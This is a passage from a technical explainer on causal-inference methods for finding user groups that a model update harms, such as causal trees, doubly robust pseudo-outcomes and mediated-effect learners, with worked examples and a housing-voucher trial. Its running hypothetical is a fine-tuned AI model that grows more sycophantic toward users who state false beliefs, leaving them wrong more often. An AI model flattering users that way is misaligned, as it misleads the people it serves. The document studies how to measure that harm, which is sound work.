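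2. In the training half, try each possible question. On either side of it, estimate the effect as the new model's success rate minus the old one's. Score the question by how far apart the two effects are, less a penalty for the extra noise that comes with smaller groups.
3. Make the best split, then repeat the search within each side. Stop before a leaf has too few users of either model. (Athey and Imbens required at least 25 of each in their simulations.)
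4. Prune the tree by cross-validation, which removes splits that don't hold up on training users left out of the tree-building.
5. Set the training outcomes aside. Sort the estimation half into the leaves, and calculate the effect and its confidence interval in each leaf from these users alone.

Before the penalty, a split's score is the share of users on one side, times the share on the other, times the squared difference between the effects on the two sides. Splitting on whether the user states a false belief scores 0.8 × 0.2 × 11.6², or about 21.5. With 10,000 users in the training half, the penalty rises by only about 1.9, so the split is worth making.

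Step 5 makes the tree "honest". The search favours splits in which chance has widened the gap between the two estimates, so estimates from the training half exaggerate the differences between groups. In simulations by Athey and Imbens, causal trees that used the same data to choose splits and estimate effects produced 90% confidence intervals that contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time. For honest trees, the figure was within one percentage point of 90%.

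*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) compared honest and non-honest estimation on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that honesty could require up to 27% more data for the same accuracy. The comparison measured accuracy in predicting individual effects, but a developer who wants to state that a particular group is worse off has more reason to use honest estimation. Reusing the same data to find groups and estimate their effects biases below-average effects downwards, making the worst group look worse than it is.

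Honesty doesn't protect against tiny leaves either. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2025) proved in *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* that standard splitting rules often create a very small leaf at the edge of the data, even when the effect is the same for everyone. The estimate in that leaf may be far from the true effect even though the tree is accurate on average. This matters a great deal in a search for harm because the lowest estimate in a tree may well come from its smallest leaf. A larger minimum leaf size helps, but it risks merging a small harmed group with its neighbours.

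### Forests, pseudo-outcomes and sorted groups

In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) average many honest trees, each grown on a random subsample, into a "causal forest". The algorithm divides the data again for each tree, so a user's data can help place the splits in one tree and estimate effects in another. The forest gives an estimate of τ(x) and a confidence interval for any set of features. The proof behind the intervals assumes that every split leaves at least a fixed fraction of users on each side, but Cattaneo and colleagues point out that standard splitting rules don't guarantee this. A forest also has no single list of leaves, so the developer still has to work out what the users with negative estimates have in common.

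Wager and Athey note that researchers generally can't check such estimates against held-out data, because they see only one outcome per person. This check is possible with prompts, because both models can answer a prompt that wasn't used to build the forest.

Other methods start by predicting the success rate under each model. Subtracting one prediction from the other can create groups that don't exist. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) simulated a treatment with no effect on anyone, which 90% of people received at one end of a feature's range and 10% at the other. Each prediction was poor where it was based on few people, so their difference showed effects that weren't there. Something similar could happen if keen users switched to the new model early.

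Kennedy's alternative, the doubly robust learner, gives each user a "pseudo-outcome":

φ = (A − π(X)) / (π(X)[1 − π(X)]) × [Y − μ_A(X)] + μ₁(X) − μ₀(X)

Here π(X) is the probability of getting the new model, μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) are the predicted success rates with the new and the old model, and μ_A(X) is the prediction for the model the user actually got. The analyst estimates these quantities on one part of the data and regresses φ on the features in another. In an experiment that splits users equally between the models, a member of group B who ends up right with the new model has φ = 2 × (1 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.54) = 0.96. One who ends up wrong has φ = −1.04. Half of the group's members with the new model end up right, so their average is −0.04, the true loss of 4 percentage points. Those with the old model also average −0.04. "Doubly robust" means that the method works as long as either π or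 the two predictions are right. In a randomised experiment the developer knows π, so poor predictions add noise but no bias.

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, propose a less demanding method. They train any machine-learning method on one part of the data to predict each person's effect. In the other part, they sort people by that prediction into, say, five groups, estimate the actual average effect in each, and compare the traits of the most and least affected. They repeat this over many random splits and report medians, because a researcher who reports only one split could keep trying splits until one gave a result they liked. Because they combine splits this way, they double the median p-value.

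This approach is valid even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions can hide harm. If the predictions sort users perfectly, the lowest fifth in the worked example is exactly group B, with an effect of −4 points. If they are noisy and half of the lowest fifth comes from group A, the average effect in that fifth is +1.8 points. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning may miss differences in effects when there are many features and few people. A positive estimate in the lowest fifth is therefore weak evidence that nobody is worse off.

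### False discoveries

Chernozhukov and colleagues reviewed 189 randomised trials in leading economics journals and found that 76 reported effects for at least one subgroup. A developer with usage data could define thousands of subgroups. If an update has no effect in any of 20 separate groups and the developer tests each for harm at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

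The size of the apparent harm is also misleading. Suppose all 20 groups gain 5.28 points, and each has 200 users per model. The standard error of each estimate is about 4.7 points, and the lowest of the 20 estimates falls on average 1.87 standard errors below the true gain. The group with the lowest estimate will therefore show an average loss of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as group B's real one. New data from the same group would show, on average, the true gain of 5.28 points.

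The same thing happens with single prompts. Suppose a developer samples each model once on group A's prompts and keeps those that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. If the prompts are equally difficult and the samples are independent, the developer keeps about 17% of them (0.68 × 0.244). Success on these prompts appears to have dropped from 100% to zero, but because of regression to the mean, a second run would give about 68% for the old model and 75.6% for the new one.

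Repeated sampling reduces this error slowly. With 20 samples per model, the standard error of the difference on one prompt is about 14 points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,000 samples per model. Pooling similar prompts usually takes less compute. With either method, the estimate of harm should come from different runs than those used to select the prompts.

For a list of candidate groups, the strictest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 groups is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. To hold that share to 10% across 20 groups, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than its rank times 0.5%, and flags every group up to that point. This suits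 a first screening, after which the developer can test the few flagged groups on fresh users or prompts. If the developer revises the groups after seeing those results, the test set has become training data, and the revised groups need to be tested on new data.

Simulation can also set the threshold for reporting a group. In *M-learner*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated data with no differences in effect and chose a threshold at which their search reported groups in only 10% of runs. They then applied the search to 1,000 simulated people with ten features, two of which mattered. It found both features in all 100 runs when the pattern was simple, but in only 57 or 68 runs, depending on the learning algorithm, when the pattern was complex. A search that rarely reports groups that don't exist may therefore still miss real ones.

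### Testing for effects of opposite sign

*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* distinguishes a quantitative interaction, where a treatment's effect differs between groups only in size, from a qualitative one, where the treatment helps one group but is useless or harmful in another. The breast-cancer drug tamoxifen shows a quantitative interaction, because it benefits patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours more than those with oestrogen-receptor-negative tumours, but still benefits both.

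The distinction matters because the size of an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose an update raises success from 50% to 60% in one group and from 90% to 94% in another. The first group gains more in percentage points (10 against 4), but the second gains more in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure (74% against 50%). A sign reversal in a yes-or-no outcome appears on both scales, because odds rise exactly when the percentage does. Group B therefore loses on both scales and group A gains on both. With an outcome such as a rating from 1 to 10, even the sign of an effect can change if the analyst stretches part of the scale.

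Gail and Simon's 1985 test is the most widely used test for a sign reversal. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have effects of opposite sign. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) explains the test for two groups. If the estimates have the same sign, the statistic is zero. Otherwise, the analyst divides each estimate by its standard error and squares the results, and the statistic is the smaller square. The p-value is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the statistic. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis if the signs differ and both estimates are more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) recommends this rule.

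Suppose 5,000 users try each model and the estimates match the true effects. Group A's gain is 7.6 standard errors from zero and group B's loss is 1.79, so the test rejects with a p-value of 0.037. Group A's gain is so clear that the result depends only on group B's loss. The rule is valid for groups the developer chose beforehand or tests on fresh data, but not for a tree's two most extreme leaves when they are tested on the data used to build the tree.

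The test is conservative when effects are small. Miller and colleagues calculate that if both effects are exactly zero, it rejects only 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, so it also has little power against slight reversals. Better methods exist when there are many groups. In a test for harm, groups with clear gains produce p-values near 1, which dilute the evidence from the other groups. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) addresses this by dropping p-values above a chosen threshold and rescaling the rest. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that on data Gail and Simon had analysed themselves, their test gives a p-value of 0.088 and the newer method gives 0.040.

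### How many users or prompts the search needs

To detect a difference between success rates p₀ and p₁ with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

For group B's fall from 54% to 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.4984 / 0.0016, or about 2,440 users per model. A fifth of users belong to the group, so the experiment needs about 12,200 users per model. Answering other questions about the same update requires very different numbers of users.

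| Question | Users per model, all groups |
|---|---|
| Does the average user gain? (+5.28 points) | 1,220 |
| Do the two groups respond differently? (11.6 points apart) | 1,740 |
| Does group B lose? (−4 points) | 12,200 |
| Does group B lose, with a correction for testing 20 groups? | 23,300 |

An experiment just large enough to show the average gain would include about 244 members of group B per model and would have only a 14% chance of detecting their loss. A developer could then truthfully report a significant improvement and no significant harm in any group. If an honest search uses half of the users to find groups and only the other half to estimate effects, the last two figures double.

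Pairing reduces the numbers for prompts, because each prompt serves both models and its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. What counts is how often the two models' results differ. If w is the share of prompts that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right, then

n = 7.84 × [w + b − (w − b)²] / (w − b)²

If the two results were unrelated within group B, w would be 27% and b 23%, and the developer would need 2,440 prompts in total instead of 2,440 users for each model. But two versions of a model usually succeed and fail on many of the same prompts, which makes both w and b smaller. If w were 10% and b 6%, the loss would still be 4 points, but about 780 prompts would be enough. The developer can take all of these prompts from group B, whereas four-fifths of the users in an ordinary experiment belong to group A. Averaging several samples per prompt further reduces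 the number of prompts needed. These reductions apply only to outcomes that the developer can measure from the reply alone.

### What total effects leave out

This kind of search can find group B but not the reason for its loss. The trees, forests and tests would give the same result in the version with easy and hard prompts, where sycophancy caused none of the loss.

The search also leaves out cases of inconsistent mediation, in which a direct gain outweighs the harm from sycophancy. Ting and Linero found a similar pattern in American survey data on smoking and medical spending. They estimated that smoking raises spending by worsening health, but that a negative direct effect largely cancels out this increase. They attributed the direct effect to variables missing from their analysis. The effect through health also varied between people, most of all with age, and they could detect this variation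 only by estimating the indirect effect separately for people with different characteristics.

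## Theory: estimating the indirect effect group by group

To find groups that sycophancy harms, including those that gain overall, a developer has to estimate the indirect effect separately for users with different features:

δ(x) = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | X = x]

In the worked example, δ is −0.4 points in group A and −12 points in group B, the users who state a false belief. Every method below relies on the assumptions needed to identify an effect through a mediator, so none can correct for an important feature that nobody recorded.

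### Regression with interactions

Social scientists call an indirect effect that varies with a feature "moderated mediation". They usually estimate it with two linear regressions. With X equal to 1 for group B and 0 for group A,

E[M] = α₀ + α₁A + α₂X + α₃AX

E[Y] = β₀ + β₁A + β₂M + β₃X + β₄AX + β₅MX

The indirect effect is the change in sycophancy times the effect of a sycophantic reply, and both can vary with X:

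δ(X) = (α₁ + α₃X) × (β₂ + β₅X)

In group A this is 0.02 × −0.20 = −0.004, and in group B it is 0.40 × −0.30 = −0.12. Both are correct because we multiply each group's own values rather than averages over all users. The indirect effect can differ between groups even if only one of the two factors does. If fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 20 percentage points for everyone, but a sycophantic reply lowered the outcome by 30 points for novices and 5 for experts, the indirect effect would be −6 points for novices and −1 for experts.

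The product of two estimates doesn't follow a normal distribution, so analysts often get its confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on random resamples of the data. *Moderating the Mediation Bootstrap for Causal Inference* (2024) compares several versions of the bootstrap and rejects the bias-corrected one because it finds effects too often.

The product is wrong if the regressions leave out an interaction between the model and the kind of reply. In the earlier variant, the new model's sycophantic replies are more persuasive, so each one lowers group B's outcome by 40 points, compared with 30 for the old model. With equal numbers of users on each model, the second regression estimates a single drop of 36 points. The product is then −14.4 points, but the indirect effect is −16. Adding the missing interactions and using the drop estimated for the new model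 corrects the error.

Curved models cause a different problem, because the same coefficient can produce different indirect effects in different groups. A probit regression, a common choice for yes-or-no variables, predicts a score and converts it to a probability along an S-shaped curve. Raising the score by 1.1 increases sycophancy from 20% to 60% in one group but only from 2% to 17% in another. If a sycophantic reply lowers the outcome by 30 points in both groups, the indirect effects are −12 and about −4.5. The analyst has to convert the scores to probabilities before multiplying by the effect of a sycophantic reply.

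Finally, a regression can detect only the patterns that the analyst includes in it. If sycophancy did damage only when a user stated a false belief about their health, the equations would need a term for that combination. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 190 pairs, and if the analyst included a term for each, most of the estimated differences would be noise.

### A pseudo-outcome for the indirect effect

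Rudolph and Díaz give each user a pseudo-outcome whose average within a group is that group's indirect effect, much as Kennedy's doubly robust learner does for the total effect. Their formula allows for a post-treatment confounder. Without one, it reduces to a formula that Farbmacher and colleagues use for average effects. As before, π(X) is the probability of getting the new model and μ₁(X) is that model's success rate. The formula also needs:

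- μ₁(M, X), the new model's success rate after a reply of kind M
- θ(X), the mediation formula's value for Y(1, M(0))
- w(M, X), the share of the old model's replies that are of kind M, divided by the new model's share

For a user of the new model,

φ = [Y − μ₁(X)] / π(X) − w(M, X) × [Y − μ₁(M, X)] / π(X) + μ₁(X) − θ(X)

For a user of the old model,

φ = −[μ₁(M, X) − θ(X)] / [1 − π(X)] + μ₁(X) − θ(X)

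Both lines end with the difference μ₁(X) − θ(X), which is the estimate a developer would get by putting predictions straight into the mediation formula. The other terms correct errors in those predictions and average to zero if the predictions are right.

Suppose an experiment assigns each user to either model with probability one half. For group B, μ₁(X) is 0.50 and θ(X) is 0.62. The new model's success rate is 0.38 after a sycophantic reply and 0.68 after any other. The ratio w is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for sycophantic replies and 0.8/0.4 = 2 for the rest. A user who gets a non-sycophantic reply from the new model and ends up wrong therefore has

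φ = 2 × (0 − 0.50) − 2 × 2 × (0 − 0.68) + (0.50 − 0.62) = 1.60

| Model and reply | User ends up | Share of group B | Pseudo-outcome | Share × pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, sycophantic | Right | 11.4% | +0.467 | +0.053 |
| New, sycophantic | Wrong | 18.6% | −0.867 | −0.161 |
| New, not sycophantic | Right | 13.6% | −0.400 | −0.054 |
| New, not sycophantic | Wrong | 6.4% | +1.600 | +0.102 |
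| Old, sycophantic | Either | 10.0% | +0.360 | +0.036 |
| Old, not sycophantic | Either | 40.0% | −0.240 | −0.096 |
| All | | 100% | | −0.120 |

The weighted mean is −0.12, the correct loss of 12 points. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes of the old model's users, because δ compares two outcomes under the new model. It uses their data only to estimate how often the old model was sycophantic. A single pseudo-outcome doesn't measure the effect on one person, so the +1.600 doesn't mean that anyone gained from being wrong.

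This method is more robust to errors than the mediation formula alone. Suppose the developer's outcome model wrongly predicts a 50% success rate after either kind of reply. The mediation formula then gives an indirect effect of zero, but the pseudo-outcomes still average −0.12. They also average −0.12 if the outcome model is right but the developer wrongly believes that both AI models are sycophantic 40% of the time, an error that would also make the mediation formula give zero. If the developer makes both mistakes, the pseudo-outcomes average zero too.

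Rudolph and Díaz's full procedure is as follows:

1. Split the users at random into five parts. Train the prediction models on four parts, use them to calculate pseudo-outcomes for the fifth, and repeat until every user has one.
2. Regress the pseudo-outcomes on features fixed before treatment, again predicting for users left out of the training.
3. Flag every user whose predicted indirect effect is harmful, which here means below zero.

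The features in step 2 can be a subset of those in step 1. For instance, a developer can adjust for question difficulty but define the groups only by whether the user states a false belief.

Rudolph and Díaz make the predictions with Super Learner, which combines several algorithms and weights them by how well they predict held-out data. This can capture complicated patterns, but it produces a list of flagged people without showing what they have in common. Rudolph and Díaz therefore also fit an adaptive lasso, a regression that drops unhelpful features. Its groups are easier to describe but may fit the effects less well.

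The method is less robust to modelling errors when there is a post-treatment confounder, such as whether the AI model knows the answer. In a randomised experiment, it still works if either the outcome model or the mediator model is wrong, but not if the model of how the treatment changes the confounder is wrong. With such a confounder, the method estimates an interventional effect, which can be negative in a group where sycophancy harmed nobody.

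When sycophancy is a score from 0 to 100, or several scores, it is hard to model how often each value occurs. Farbmacher and colleagues instead use the mediator to predict which model a user had. In group B, 75% of sycophantic replies come from the new model, so the odds that such a reply came from the old model are 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, the same as w.

With accurate predictions, about 200 members of group B would give an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point loss through sycophancy. Detecting the group's total loss of 4 points would take about 4,900 members. The indirect effect needs a smaller sample because it is three times as large and its pseudo-outcomes vary less. But the smaller sample is enough only if the extra assumptions hold. In the version with easy and hard prompts, those assumptions fail unless the developer records difficulty.

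However, recording difficulty can add a lot of noise. On the hard prompts, only 10% of the new model's replies were not sycophantic, compared with 60% of the old model's, so w is 6. A user who gets one of the new model's rare non-sycophantic replies has a pseudo-outcome of −7.4 if they end up right and +2.6 if they end up wrong, and a few such users can change the estimate substantially.

If the groups are known in advance, the developer can skip the search and average the pseudo-outcomes in each group. Aklin and colleagues did this in their experiment on political candidates, which had about 4,500 participants. Respondents guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, against 30% of white ones. A candidate being Black rather than white had a positive indirect effect through assumed party among Democratic respondents and a negative one among Republicans. An average over all respondents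 would have hidden much of this. Aklin and colleagues also regressed the pseudo-outcomes on age, education, ideology and other features to see which were associated with differences in the indirect effect. Both the group averages and the regression give valid standard errors.

They also checked their assumptions with a third experiment, which randomised race, left out party and recorded votes. If the assumptions hold and the predictions are good, the support for each kind of candidate in this experiment should match the support calculated from the other two. An analyst can compare the two figures in each group separately and put less trust in the estimates for groups where they differ. A developer who had randomised the kind of reply could likewise compare the calculated success rates with those from an ordinary A/B test.

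### Bayesian causal mediation forests

Ting and Linero keep the two equations of moderated mediation but let a machine-learning method decide how each coefficient depends on the features:

M(a) = μₘ(X) + a·τₘ(X) + noise

Y(a, m) = μ(X) + a·ζ(X) + m·d(X) + noise

The direct effect is ζ(x), and the indirect effect is τₘ(x) × d(x). For group B, τₘ is 0.40, d is −0.30 and ζ is 0.08. For a yes-or-no mediator, a probit model replaces the first equation, and the indirect effect is d(x) multiplied by the change in probability.

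Each of the five functions is a sum of many small decision trees. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a set of expectations that are then updated with the data. With the usual prior, 95% of trees split at least once. For the functions that govern the effects, Ting and Linero suggest lowering this to about 50% and using only around 20 trees. A tree that doesn't split adds the same amount for everyone, so this prior favours equal effects. This is called shrinkage, and it means the method reports differences only when the data clearly support them.

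Shrinkage can cause bias. For example, if the statistical model shrinks the influence of question difficulty too far, the estimated effect of sycophancy may include wrong answers that are due to hard questions. To prevent this, Ting and Linero first predict each person's mediator under both treatments and add the predictions to the outcome equation as extra features. For a developer, the predictions would be each user's chances of a sycophantic reply from the old model and from the new one.

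The fitted model estimates the indirect effect for each individual but doesn't sort individuals into groups. Ting and Linero therefore fit one ordinary decision tree to these estimates and treat each leaf as a group. They then use the full model to calculate each group's average effect and its uncertainty.

Their study of smoking and medical spending used data on 16,113 people from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. The mediator was self-rated health, scored from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), and the outcome was the logarithm of annual spending. Non-smokers spent more in the raw data, so the analysis depended heavily on its adjustment for age, income and other features. The tree split people by race, age and sex. The indirect effect of smoking through health was largest among white people aged 34 to 66 and smallest among non-white people under 34.

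The example also shows how easily such an analysis can break the rules for choosing features and samples. Ting and Linero adjusted for body mass index, which they say smoking may affect. They also left out people with no medical spending, which they acknowledge is a problem because smoking probably affects whether someone spends anything.

An ordinary linear model with interactions gave much more varied estimates than the forest on the same data, many positive and many negative. Its estimates for Pacific Islanders, of whom only 13 in the sample smoked, were implausible, while the forest pulled its estimates for them towards those for other groups. The forest also predicted held-out data slightly better, with a correlation for spending of 0.454, against 0.431 for the linear model.

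In simulations based on the survey, with both models fitted to about 8,000 people, the forest's typical error for individual indirect effects was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the linear model, when the data came from the forest's own equations. The two did equally well when the data came from a linear model.

The drawback is serious in a search for harm. The forest's 95% intervals contained the true effect less often for people whose effects were far from the average. When a small group suffers while most users gain, the group's effect is far from the average, and shrinkage will make its loss look milder than it is. The outcome equation also leaves out any interaction between treatment and mediator, so the forest would not find the −16 points in the variant with more persuasive replies.

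### The M-learner

Li and colleagues present their M-learner as the first method designed to find groups with different indirect effects, although the two methods above are older. In terms of fine-tuning, it works as follows:

1. Train one model to predict sycophancy from X with the old model, another to predict it with the new one, and a third to predict the outcome from X and M with the new one. Estimate each user's indirect effect as the predicted outcome at the new level of sycophancy minus the predicted outcome at the old level.
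2. For every pair of users, calculate the squared difference between their estimated effects.
3. Use these distances to place the users on a two-dimensional map, and sort them into clusters. Repeat with different numbers of clusters (from two to five if there are ten features).
4. For each number of clusters, fit a decision tree that predicts a user's cluster from their features. The leaves of the tree are the candidate groups.
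5. Choose the tree whose leaves differ most significantly in the treatment's effect on the mediator. As in the search by total effect, report it only if the p-value is below a simulated threshold, here one that yields groups in 10% of runs with no indirect effect.

Their simulations with a mediator again had ten features, two of which mattered. The table shows how many of 100 runs found both. The ranges cover cases where all of the effect ran through the mediator and cases where only part of it did.

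| Pattern and sample size | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 1,000 people | 98–99 | 100 |
| Simple, 500 people | 89–96 | 91–92 |
| Complex, 1,000 people | 54–69 | 93–97 |
| Complex, 500 people | 13–23 | 57–76 |

The choice between random forests and XGBoost, two standard ways of combining decision trees, made little difference for simple patterns but a large one for complex patterns. The groups found were also too small on average. At the larger sample size, they had between 187 and 229 people, while the true group had 251.

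The false alarm rate was somewhat above the 10% target in some tests. With 1,000 people, the method reported groups in 16 or 17 of 100 runs when the treatment didn't affect the mediator but the mediator affected the outcome. When the indirect effect was the same for everyone, the method reported groups in 6 runs with random forests and 13 with XGBoost.

The test in step 5 doesn't use the outcome. If sycophancy rose by 20 points for both novices and experts but harmed the novices far more, the test would detect no difference. Groups could also pass the test if they differed only in how much sycophancy rose, even if sycophancy did no harm. The simulations don't cover this second case, because the treatment left the mediator unchanged in both scenarios with no indirect effect.

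A yes-or-no mediator causes a problem in step 1. For group B, the method would predict the outcome at sycophancy levels of 0.6 and 0.2, but the outcome model was fitted only to replies coded 1 or 0. A decision tree that splits at 0.5 would treat 0.6 as 1 and 0.2 as 0, giving an indirect effect of −30 points instead of −12. In group A, where the levels are 0.12 and 0.10, it would give an indirect effect of zero. The analyst should instead average over the two kinds of reply, as the mediation formula does. Li and colleagues used continuous mediators.

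The M-learner was also applied to JOBS II, a trial of job-search training for 899 unemployed people. The outcome was depressive symptoms, and the mediator was confidence in looking for work. Over the whole sample, the indirect effect was small and not significant (−0.015, p = 0.21). The M-learner divided people by occupation into a group of 534 in which training reduced symptoms through confidence (−0.030, p = 0.010) and a group of 365 in which it didn't (+0.005, p = 0.75). These p-values are probably too low, because the same data were used to define the groups and to test the effects.

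When Li and colleagues searched by total effect instead, they found four groups, including one of 236 people whose symptoms got worse with training (+0.145, p = 0.03). Almost none of that increase came through confidence, so the search by indirect effect had grouped these people with others. A developer who searches only for harm through sycophancy could likewise miss a group that fine-tuning harms in another way.

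*Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) later extended the method to outcomes measured as the time until an event. *SurroPilot* (2026) builds that version into a platform for analysing clinical trials and keeps a calibration step to filter out groups that may be due to chance.

### Several mediators

Fine-tuning may change the length and confidence of replies as well as their sycophancy. *Heterogeneous Indirect Effects for Multiple Mediators using Interventional Effect Models* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2019) estimates a separate interventional effect through each mediator and lets it vary with users' features. It uses a single regression for the average outcome, with one input for the treatment and one for each mediator. Each mediator's input indicates whether that mediator follows its old or new distribution. An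 interaction between the input for sycophancy and a user's group measures how the effect through sycophancy differs between groups. The analyst doesn't need to know whether length affects sycophancy or the reverse, and the mediators may share unmeasured causes. But the features must still account for anything that affects both the mediators and the outcome.

The separate effects don't always add up to the joint effect. Suppose a reply misleads users only if it is both sycophantic and confident. Half of each model's replies are sycophantic and half are confident. In the old model the two traits are unrelated, so 25% of replies have both. In the new model they always occur together, so 50% do. The new model therefore misleads another 25% of users, but neither trait has become more common, so the effect through each on its own is zero. Loh and colleagues attribute the whole increase to the "mutual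 dependence" of the mediators.

One way to fit the regression is to weight users by how likely their mediator values are under each treatment. This doesn't require an outcome model, but a few large weights can distort the result. Another way is to simulate mediator values and predict the resulting outcomes. This avoids the weights, but it requires a correct outcome model and may extrapolate to combinations of values that rarely occur in the data.

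### Choosing between the methods

| Method | If a model is wrong | Data needed | Groups | If the effect is the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with interactions | Biased by a missing interaction or curve | Least, with a few groups chosen in advance | Readable, but the analyst must propose them | Few false alarms with few tests; unstable in small groups |
| Rudolph and Díaz | Still correct if either the outcome or the mediator model is right (randomised treatment, no post-treatment confounder) | Many users where a kind of reply is rare | Unreadable with Super Learner, readable with the lasso | No built-in test, so noise can flag people |
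| Ting and Linero | Biased if treatment and mediator interact | About 8,000 people in the simulations | Readable, from a summary tree | Pulls estimates together, so it seldom reports false differences |
| Li and colleagues | Biased by errors in any of the three predictions | 500 people for simple patterns, 1,000 or more for complex ones | Readable, from a tree | Reported groups in 6 to 17 of 100 simulated runs |

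Rudolph and Díaz's procedure flags users based only on the sign of a prediction. If sycophancy had no effect on anyone, the predictions would scatter around zero and the procedure might flag about half of all users. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that too much flexibility is usually more dangerous than too little when estimating how effects vary. This favours the forest for a first search, but the forest is also the most likely to understate a severe loss in a small group.

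A developer can avoid this by using one method to find groups and another to measure their losses. They can use a forest or a tree to find groups in one half of the users, then estimate each group's indirect effect by averaging its members' pseudo-outcomes in the other half. The second step doesn't shrink the estimates and still works if one of the two main predictions is wrong. With 500 members of group B in the second half, the 95% interval would run from about −17 to −7 points.

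### Why a flag is not a treatment rule

In the worked example, Rudolph and Díaz's procedure would flag every user if its predictions were accurate, because the indirect effect is negative in both groups. A developer who kept every flagged user on the old model would lose the average gain of 5.28 points.

Rudolph and Díaz show that their flag can be written as a treatment rule, but this rule minimises only the harm through the mediator and ignores the direct effect. They therefore call the flagged group descriptive and say that a treatment decision should also consider the predicted direct effect, ethics, costs and qualitative evidence. The first version of their paper was subtitled "Learning a treatment strategy to prevent harmful indirect effects". The journal version, *When the ends do not justify the means* (Rudolph and Díaz, 2022), changed this to "Learning who is predicted to have harmful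 indirect effects".

They do accept that harm through a mediator can sometimes outweigh an overall benefit, because it may be a sign of wider harm that the outcome doesn't measure, such as discrimination at a new school. Sycophancy could raise the same concern. If a model gave a group more right answers but also made its members less willing to repair their personal conflicts, the total effect on right answers would not include that harm. The developer would need to measure the second outcome directly, since the size of the harm can't be worked out from the indirect effect on right answers.

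## A housing-voucher trial: harmed groups and harmed individuals

Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment that tested whether moving to a better-off neighbourhood helps poor families. Congress mandated it, and 4,604 households from distressed inner-city housing in five cities joined between 1994 and 1998, according to *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence*. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 1,819 households were randomly assigned to get a voucher for housing in low-poverty areas only, 1,346 to get an ordinary "Section 8" rent voucher that they could use anywhere, and 1,439 to get no voucher.

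The experiment has much the same structure as the fine-tuning problem. It assigned vouchers to families at random, but it did not assign the schools and neighbourhoods their children ended up in, and those surroundings could help some children and harm others. The table matches the parts of the fine-tuning problem to those of Rudolph and Díaz's analysis, which uses their pseudo-outcome method to search for people harmed through a mediator.

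| | Housing trial | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Offer of a voucher | New model instead of the old one |
| Features fixed beforehand | Parent's education, earlier problems at school, neighbourhood safety and others | Topic, difficulty, whether the user states a false belief |
| Post-treatment confounder | Whether the family moved with the voucher | What the model knows |
| Mediator | Nine measures of schools, neighbourhoods and moves | Sycophancy |
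| Outcome | Alcohol use in the past month | Whether the user ends up right |

One difference is that families could ignore the offer. They used 48% of the low-poverty vouchers and 63% of the ordinary ones, or about 54% overall. The estimates below compare families who were offered a voucher with families who weren't, so they include many offered families who never moved with one.

The first evaluation, four to seven years later, found that girls offered vouchers had less delinquency and risky behaviour, but boys did not. *Associations of Housing Mobility Interventions for Children in High-Poverty Neighborhoods* (Kessler, Duncan and colleagues, 2014) found a similar split in mental health after 10 to 15 years. Among boys, 6.2% of the low-poverty voucher group had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1.9% of those without a voucher. The rates of conduct disorder were 6.4% and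 2.1%. Girls offered vouchers had less depression and conduct disorder.

### Boys, vouchers and alcohol

Rudolph and Díaz introduced their method in a 2021 preprint, where they applied it to data on about 2,100 adolescent boys from four of the cities. A positive effect is harmful because it means more drinking. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The direct effects follow by subtraction.

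| | All boys get the offer | Flagged boys don't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, through school and neighbourhood | +4.3 (−10.1 to +18.7) | 0.0 (−6.9 to +7.0) |
| Direct effect | −11.2 | −2.3 |
| Total effect | −6.8 (−28.8 to +10.5) | −2.2 (−15.0 to +10.5) |

Vouchers appear to reduce drinking overall, even though the path through school and neighbourhood increases it. Withholding vouchers from the flagged boys would remove the 4.3 points of harm through that path but also the 8.9 points of direct benefit, so drinking would be 4.6 points higher than if every boy got the offer. By these estimates, the flagged boys as a group were better off with a voucher.

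About a third of the total benefit remains, which is an encouraging sign that the method found the right boys. If it had picked boys at random, removing 99% of the indirect harm would have removed 99% of the benefit too. The fall in the indirect effect to zero doesn't show that the method found the right boys, because withholding vouchers from everyone would also reduce the effect to zero.

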